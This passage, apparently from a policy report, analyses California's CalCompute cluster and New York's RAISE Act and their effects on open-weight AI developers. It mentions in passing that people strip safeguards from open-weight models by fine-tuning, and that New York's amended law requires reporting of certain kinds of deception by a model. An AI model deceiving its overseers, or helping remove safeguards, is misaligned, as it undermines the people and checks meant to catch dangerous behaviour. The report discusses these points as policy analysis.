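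The framework had to cover California's existing computing resources, the cost of the new cluster, possible funding sources, and how to decide who could use the cluster. The rules on access mattered most for open research, and the bill left them to the consortium. It did not give priority to people who would publish their results or weights, so a start-up might have used public machines to train a closed model.

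SB 53 kept nearly all of this, repeating the provisions on the consortium, the two purposes and the preference for the University of California almost word for word. The bill moved the deadline to 1 January 2027, and the consortium would dissolve once it had submitted its report.

Under both bills, the CalCompute section would take effect only if the legislature appropriated money for it. SB 53 could therefore become law without anyone having to start work on CalCompute.

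### Did CalCompute win anyone over?

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face said in their August 2024 letter to Wiener that they "applaud" CalCompute because it would provide the computing needed to build AI and foster equitable innovation. It was the only specific provision they praised. They also asked for significant changes to the bill's "fundamental structure", and after the bill passed, Mozilla urged Newsom to look for alternatives.

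No organization appears to have changed its position on SB 1047 because of CalCompute. CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI*, a commentary published the year after the veto, said that many people had overlooked it. Those who did notice it had reason to discount it, because the bill provided only for a report, and only if a future budget paid for one. The three organizations also worried that large companies would stop publishing models, and a public cluster could make up for that only if it was large enough to train replacements.

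The University of California supported SB 53, according to the Senate's floor analysis of September 2025. The university had an obvious interest in CalCompute, a cluster it might host, but the analysis does not give its reasons for supporting the bill. The bill's sponsors emphasized CalCompute more this time, arguing in a letter quoted in the analysis that it would "advance and democratize AI research in California".

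### What $100 million would buy

Neither bill set a budget for the cluster. Suppose the state spent $100 million over four years, or $25 million a year, and each hour on an H100 chip cost $2, as in the earlier example. That price has to cover the chip, electricity, building and staff. The state would get 12.5 million chip-hours a year, or about 1,400 chips running day and night.

The table shows how much of one year's supply some projects would use. It uses the same chip speed and rule for estimating training compute as the earlier examples.

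| Project | Chip-hours | Cost | Share of one year's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 400-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens | 500 | $1,000 | 0.004% |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens | 15,000 | $29,000 | 0.1% |
| Run one copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 for a month | 18,000 | $35,000 | 0.1% |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens | 410,000 | $820,000 | 3% |
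| Train a model with the estimated compute of gpt-oss-120b | 3.4 million | $6.8 million | 27% |
| Train a model with 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $139 million | 556% |

The Kimi K3 row assumes 24 chips, enough to hold 2.8 trillion parameters at four bits each with some memory to spare.

One training run of 10^26 FLOP would take the whole cluster more than five and a half years, and its funding would run out after four. At this scale, CalCompute could not have replaced the frontier models that critics feared companies would stop publishing.

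The cluster would be much more useful for research on smaller models. *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, used models with 6.9 billion parameters. A university group could train dozens of models that size from scratch, changing one thing at a time, and every eight or nine runs would use about 1 percent of the annual budget. It could then repeat the most promising tests on models ten times as large, which few academic groups can afford to do. Those tests would help show whether a safeguard still works in larger models. Experiments on the cluster could not settle whether filtering works at 10^26 FLOP.

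Researchers could also study large models that others had published, by fine-tuning one to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, examining its internals, or checking another group's results. These projects are cheap by the table's standards, but many university laboratories do not have 24 high-end chips in one place. The projects also depend on companies continuing to release weights. If SB 1047 had deterred those releases, as its critics predicted, CalCompute's users would have lost some of their best research material.

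Training a competitive open-weight model is a middle case. Considering compute alone, the cluster could train three models a year comparable to gpt-oss-120b, but that would leave only about a fifth of its chip-hours for everyone else. A committee dividing time among hundreds of applicants would find it hard to give one team a quarter of the machines for a year, but it could reasonably do so for a model that many other researchers would use, especially if the team also published its data and training code.

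None of this work would have made the users regulated developers. Even a project that used the entire cluster for a year would have performed 1.8×10^25 operations, which is below SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold and less than a fifth of its threshold for a new covered model.

Other public programs have similar limits. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, puts the US government's pilot program at roughly 5,000 H100s and considers that insufficient for the country's research needs. At the speed in the example, those chips together would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations. The coalition also lists a £300 million British program and a European Union budget of €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Marketplace reported that large technology companies each have hundreds of thousands of chips, or millions.

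California's universities already share some machines. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2026) helps run a network called CENIC AIR, which had 1,044 graphics processors at more than 20 campuses in March 2026. Each college buys and houses its own hardware, while SDSC and its partner CENIC handle specialist operations. The network includes community colleges, which seldom have their own supercomputing staff. It has not far below the 1,400 chips in the example, but chips spread across campuses are poorly suited to training one large model because they have to exchange data constantly. Some universities are also building their own AI data centers, as inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reported in November.

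### A consortium without an appropriation

Before SB 53 passed, GovOps estimated that the consortium and its report would cost $2.5 million, according to the Senate's analysis. GovOps could not break the figure down, but it expected to use contract workers because the deadline was short. The cost of the cluster was unknown. According to the analysis, the cluster might put significant pressure on the University of California's budget, though private donations could relieve some of it.

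The state did not provide the $2.5 million. The California State Assembly's *Agenda* (2026) for a 28 April budget hearing includes a request for one permanent post and $360,000 for temporary help to implement SB 53, but it came from the Department of Technology, which must review the law's definitions each year. None of the four GovOps items on the agenda was for CalCompute. One was for $4 million a year for a program that funds new teaching methods at public colleges, so the sum CalCompute needed was small even by that agency's standards.

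The state then left CalCompute out of the budget in its May review, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). An independent group that had been working with GovOps decided to form a consortium itself. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the agency "gave us their blessing". The members include researchers from seven California universities, among them the University of Southern California and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and outside organizations such as New York's Empire AI.

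This group is separate from the consortium described in SB 53. The UC CalCompute Coalition had explained that the official consortium could not exist until the legislature appropriated money. The new group did not need the appointments that SB 53 requires. Without an appropriation, the law's deadline does not bind anyone, but the group still plans to finish a report by 1 January 2027.

It has tried to do so on very little money. In an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, the group, which also uses the name CalCompute, said it was a nonprofit, not a government agency. It asked for about $13,700, around half a percent of GovOps' estimate. The request consisted of $3,700 for AI tools to help with research and writing and $10,000 to rent computing power. At $2 an hour, $10,000 buys 5,000 chip-hours, enough to fine-tune the 400-billion-parameter model in the table ten times.

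The appeal divides the report into three parts. The first, planned for September, covers existing resources, costs and whether the state should rent or own its machines. The second, planned for October, covers who may use the cluster and how it should relate to the University of California. The third, due in December, covers workers and partnerships. The group also wants to find ways to prevent misuse of open-weight models on the cluster, and to test how well those models resist harmful modification. CalCompute could prevent misuse more easily than the models' developers could, because a cluster's operator can monitor jobs and stop them. It would be harder to decide how closely to monitor researchers who legitimately make models dangerous in order to study them.

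GovOps still recommends a publicly owned and operated CalCompute cluster. In its report on AI safety legislation, published on 16 November 2026, it proposes that independent researchers could use the cluster to test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks, according to StateScoop. Newsom's office promoted the report two days later in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The proposal returns to something like the safety focus of February 2024. Romo supports it but told StateScoop that oversight was "such a small aspect" of what communities needed. The consortium also wants to help nonprofits and community organizations that cannot afford commercial AI services.

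GovOps proposes to fund the cluster with a surcharge on the fees AI developers would pay outside organizations for safety verification. CalCompute would then have money from outside the general budget, which has already failed to fund it once. But the surcharge might not raise much. At 10 percent, it would raise the example's $25 million a year only if developers spent $250 million on verification. If each review cost $500,000, that would mean 500 reviews a year, and only a few companies train models above 10^26 FLOP. A surcharge could more easily pay for a small cluster for testing existing models than for one that trains large new ones.

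### New York's Empire AI

New York had funding from the start for Empire AI, a $400 million consortium of universities and research institutions. The UC CalCompute Coalition calls it the closest American equivalent to CalCompute. It already runs machines at the University at Buffalo. At $2 per chip-hour, $400 million would pay for almost three training runs of 10^26 FLOP, but Empire AI has to spread its budget over several years and many research groups. Its users can therefore do the same kinds of work as in the California example, on a larger scale.

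New York created Empire AI separately from the RAISE Act, so the computing program did not depend on legislators agreeing on rules for developers. In California, the veto of SB 1047 also stopped the plan for the CalCompute cluster.

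## The RAISE Act from its first text to its amended form

Bores and Gounardes modeled the RAISE Act on SB 1047 but left out the provisions that had drawn the most objections from open-weight developers. The first Senate version, dated 27 March (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), had no shutdown duty, no fine-tuning threshold and no separate category for modified copies. It also had no duties for cloud companies, no new regulator and no public computing cluster.

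The March text did keep several other parts of SB 1047, including annual outside audits, whistleblower protections and a ban on contracts that shift liability to users. It also required a company to write a safety protocol before training its first very expensive model. Legislators had cut all of these provisions by June.

### What the June 2025 text required

The amended version that both chambers passed, also titled the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), put all of its duties on "large developers", which had to have spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to:

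- write a safety and security protocol and publish it with redactions;
- record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- adopt "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In their tests, large developers had to consider whether people could modify the model, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk. This included what others might do with openly released weights. But the cybersecurity duties applied only to models "within the large developer's control", so developers did not have to secure copies that others had downloaded.

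The bill also prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included making a model available for others to copy or modify, so the rule applied to publishing weights. This was a shorter form of SB 1047's release rule, and it was open to the same objection that it would ban open models at the frontier. But the word "create" gave developers a better answer than they had in California, because a company could argue that releasing a model no more dangerous than those already available for download created little new risk.

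The New York bill's definition of critical harm was also narrower than SB 1047's. It required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime for a person. The definition would therefore have excluded a cyberattack by a human hacker who got precise instructions from a model, which SB 1047 would have counted if the attack was sufficiently destructive.

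Incident reports could have been a bigger burden for open-weight developers. A large developer had 72 hours to report each safety incident "affecting the frontier model", whether or not it controlled the copy involved. Reportable incidents included malicious use of the weights and the failure of "controls limiting the ability to modify a frontier model", if either showed an increased risk of critical harm. People routinely remove the safeguards from open-weight models and publish the result, so a developer might have had to decide whether each altered copy it heard about showed a greater danger than the developer had already assumed.

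The Attorney General could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but not damages. The March text had set the maximums at 5 and 15 percent of what the developer had spent on compute for its frontier models. The change to fixed amounts raised the maximums for developers that had spent less than $200 million and lowered them for those that had spent more.

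### Harm done by somebody else

If an open-weight model contributes to a disaster, there will often be a human attacker between the developer and the victims. The June text attributed harm inflicted by such a person to the developer only if all three of these conditions held:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
2. The attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.
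3. An alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

Under the March text, the only test was whether the developer had made it substantially easier or more likely for the attacker to cause the harm. The new test was part of the definition of critical harm, so it also limited the rule against risky deployment.

The second condition favored developers because a company could foresee that one of its model's million users would attempt serious harm, yet still argue that a mass killing is not a *probable* consequence of publishing a general-purpose model.

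The third condition is harder to apply to published weights. If no known safeguard survives fine-tuning, the developer could have argued that no better design would have prevented the attack. The Attorney General would have answered that the developer could have kept the weights private. A court would have had to decide whether keeping a model closed is a "security measure" in the bill's sense. If it is not, the bill would have been most lenient toward the models hardest to make safe. A developer that had not tried filtering dangerous material out of its training data would have had a weaker defense, because filtering is plainly an alternative design.

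### The distillation test

Knowledge distillation can give a smaller model abilities similar to those of the larger model it learns from, at a much lower cost. The June bill treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the larger model had used more than 10^26 FLOP, at a compute cost of over $100 million, and the distillation had used more than $5 million of compute. The March text had no minimum cost for the distillation.

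The drafters may have been thinking of DeepSeek. Its V3 model became famous in early 2025 for a reported training cost of about $5.6 million, and OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models. Open weights make distillation easier, though they are not required for it. Companies that serve closed models usually forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, while many open licenses allow it.

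Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that took just over 10^26 FLOP and $139 million to train, as in the earlier examples. A start-up then spends $6 million distilling it:

1. The original model exceeds both thresholds, so it is a frontier model.
2. The start-up trains a smaller model on the original's outputs and achieves similar capabilities, which meets the bill's definition of knowledge distillation.
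3. The training run cost more than $5 million, so the new model is a frontier model too. At $2 per chip-hour, $6 million buys about 4.3×10^24 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the usual threshold.
4. The start-up has spent only $6 million on training frontier models. It needs to have spent more than $100 million to be a large developer, so it has no duties under the bill.

Only models that counted as frontier models contributed to the $100 million total, and only the cost of each one's final training run counted. A company that did nothing but distill would have had to do a lot of it:

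| Distillation runs | Total cost | Amount that counts | Large developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at $6 million | $6 million | $6 million | No |
| Ten at $6 million | $60 million | $60 million | No |
| Seventeen at $6 million | $102 million | $102 million | Yes |
| Thirty at $4 million | $120 million | Nothing | No |

The start-up still had some reason to worry. The developer of the original model had to test whether people could use it to create another frontier model in a dangerous way, and a $6 million distillation counted as creating one. A cautious developer might have forbidden distillation in its license or withheld the weights. The bill also did not explain how to measure whether two models had "similar or equivalent capabilities". A founder who learned that the company's product was legally a "frontier model" might not have read on to the definition of a large developer.

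The test would have had more effect on companies that were already large developers. Such a company could train a very large model, keep it private and publish a distilled version. SB 1047 would usually not have covered the smaller model, but New York's June bill would have if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The estimated training compute for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would cost $6.8 million at the example's prices, which is above that threshold, but it is unclear whether OpenAI produced the model in a way that met the bill's definition.

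The bill would probably not have covered DeepSeek itself. Even if DeepSeek had distilled V3 from a frontier model, a training run of that size would have left the company far below the $100 million threshold.

### The objections and the sponsors' replies

The AI Alliance objected most directly on behalf of open development. According to The Verge, the group wrote to New York legislators in June 2025 to express "deep concern" about the bill, which it considered unworkable, and later paid for online advertisements against it. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, attacked the bill on X as another "stupid" state law that would hurt the United States while its rivals raced ahead. His argument was about competition with China and would apply to almost any state law on frontier models.

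Some of the more specific complaints came from Anthropic, a closed developer. Its co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that the bill defined a safety incident too broadly, that 72 hours was very short for reporting one, and that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could threaten smaller companies. Open-weight developers had more reason than Anthropic to worry about the definition, because so many people can alter their models.

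Gounardes told TechCrunch that Clark's criticism was wrong because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies. He also said he had tried to avoid chilling the work of start-ups and academic researchers, a common complaint about SB 1047. The bill's text mostly supports him. A company that fine-tuned or distilled other people's models had no duties until it had spent more than $100 million, and accredited colleges and universities were exempt to the extent that they were doing academic research. But his reply did not address the possibility that small companies could lose access to models if the models' developers became more cautious.

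Some opponents predicted that companies would stop offering their best models in New York. Bores told TechCrunch that companies had no economic reason to do so. His argument is convincing for a company that sells access to its model, since New York is a very large market, but less convincing for one that gives its weights away and earns nothing from downloads there. Even so, that second company could not easily have avoided the bill by not offering its model in New York, because the bill applied to frontier models "operating in whole or in part" in the state, and anyone there could run a copy.

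### Hochul's negotiation

Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and Bores then agreed to adopt much of SB 53 while keeping some of New York's own provisions. Berman and Oberfield (2025), writing days after she signed the bill, thought business concerns had influenced the governor and that the bill's reach had been "dampened considerably" by the changes. Bores was more positive, saying the law had "raised the floor" for AI safety legislation, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

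Part of Hochul's signing memorandum directly concerned open-weight models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces her statement that when an "unaffiliated third party" has modified a frontier model, the incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. A developer that cannot inspect an attacker's computer could report what it has heard and explain what it cannot find out.

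The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the chapter amendment that followed, contains no such clause. The state could still add one in regulations or a reporting form. The memorandum also suggests that Hochul expected developers to report incidents involving other people's modified copies, at least sometimes. The amended law, like California's, does not settle whether they must.

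### What changed, and for whom

| Subject | June 2025 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | No separate test |
| Unreasonably risky deployment | Forbidden | Allowed, with a transparency report |
| Harm by third parties | Three conditions | A model must "materially contribute" to the harm |
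| Incidents without death, injury or catastrophic harm | Several kinds | Only certain kinds of deception by a model |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Exempt universities | Any accredited institution doing academic research | Only those in New York, plus the Empire AI consortium |

Legislators replaced the whole text, so it is hard to tell which critics caused which changes. The wish for uniform rules explains most of the changes, including the switch to a revenue test and the removal of the distillation test. SB 53 had no distillation test, so copying its definitions would have removed New York's even if nobody had objected to it.

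The lower penalties mainly addressed larger companies' objections, since the higher penalties had never applied to small companies. The narrower definition of an incident addressed Clark's complaint and helped open-weight developers, who no longer have to report a modified copy merely because its safeguards failed. Hochul's statement about third-party modifications is the clearest concession to open-weight developers, but it is not in the law.

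The removal of the deployment rule probably helped open-weight developers more than any other change, although it does not mention them. Under the June text, a court could have decided that a model was too dangerous to publish. The amended law lets a large developer make that decision under its own published framework.

The new coverage tests increased duties for some companies and reduced them for others. A company with $600 million in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP for $80 million would have been outside the June bill but has the full set of duties under the amended law. A company with $50 million in revenue and a $300 million model now has only the basic duties, and the Attorney General cannot fine it under the penalties section.

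The amendments narrowed the exemption for universities. The June text exempted academic research at accredited universities anywhere, so it would have protected a Stanford laboratory whose model had users in New York. The amended law exempts only institutions in New York. This matters little while no university can afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP.

### What still differs from California

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that the amended act still diverges from SB 53 in a few important ways. An open-weight developer that has prepared for California's law will notice these differences:

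| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Fees | None | Large developers share the cost of administering the law |
| New reporting rules | Need a new law | A state office can add them by regulation |
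| Universities | No exemption | Academic research at New York institutions exempt |
| Whistleblower protections | Included | Not included |
| Maximum penalty for repeat violations | $1 million | $3 million |

New York's reporting deadline is the hardest of these for a developer that has published its weights. If the developer reads in a newspaper that attackers may have used its model, it often has no logs to check, and it may have only 72 hours to report once it has enough facts for a "reasonable belief". Hochul's statement would help most here, because the developer could report its suspicion without appearing to know more than it does. California and New York have the same 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers.

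The registration rule puts a condition on publication that California does not have. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has filed its statement and paid its share of the costs. Privately held companies must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or who did in the past five years. A company that publishes weights without filing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes. The filing requirement is administrative and does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

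A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. The office can require more reporting or publication if it decides this would improve safety and transparency. For example, it could ask large developers to report whether they tested a fine-tuned version of a model before publishing the weights. The law does not expressly let the office forbid a release.

Gounardes wants to give the office more power. In May 2026 he introduced *Relates to minimum standards for large frontier developer frontier AI frameworks* (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill S10456*, 2026). The bill would require the office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consult academics, civil society and developers of foundation models, including small ones, but the bill does not mention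 the open-source community. If the standards covered decisions about release, they could restore part of the rule that Hochul's agreement removed. The bill was referred to a Senate committee.

### Federal preemption

As of early December 2026, federal action does not appear to have weakened either state's law. Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating the task force does not by itself displace any of them. The department appears to have first tried to invalidate a state law under the order in April 2026, when it intervened against Colorado's AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported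 that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Their later FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases, but would still create a national standard for transparency, audits and incident reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, impose a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Congress has enacted none of these proposals. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard could follow.

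The June draft of the federal bill left in place state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. California and New York both treat publishing weights as deployment, so their transparency and incident reporting rules might have survived, but their rules on unreleased weights might not have. The Senate proposal could be much stricter than either state's law, because it would let the federal government block unsafe models, and the government could use that power to stop a company from publishing its weights.
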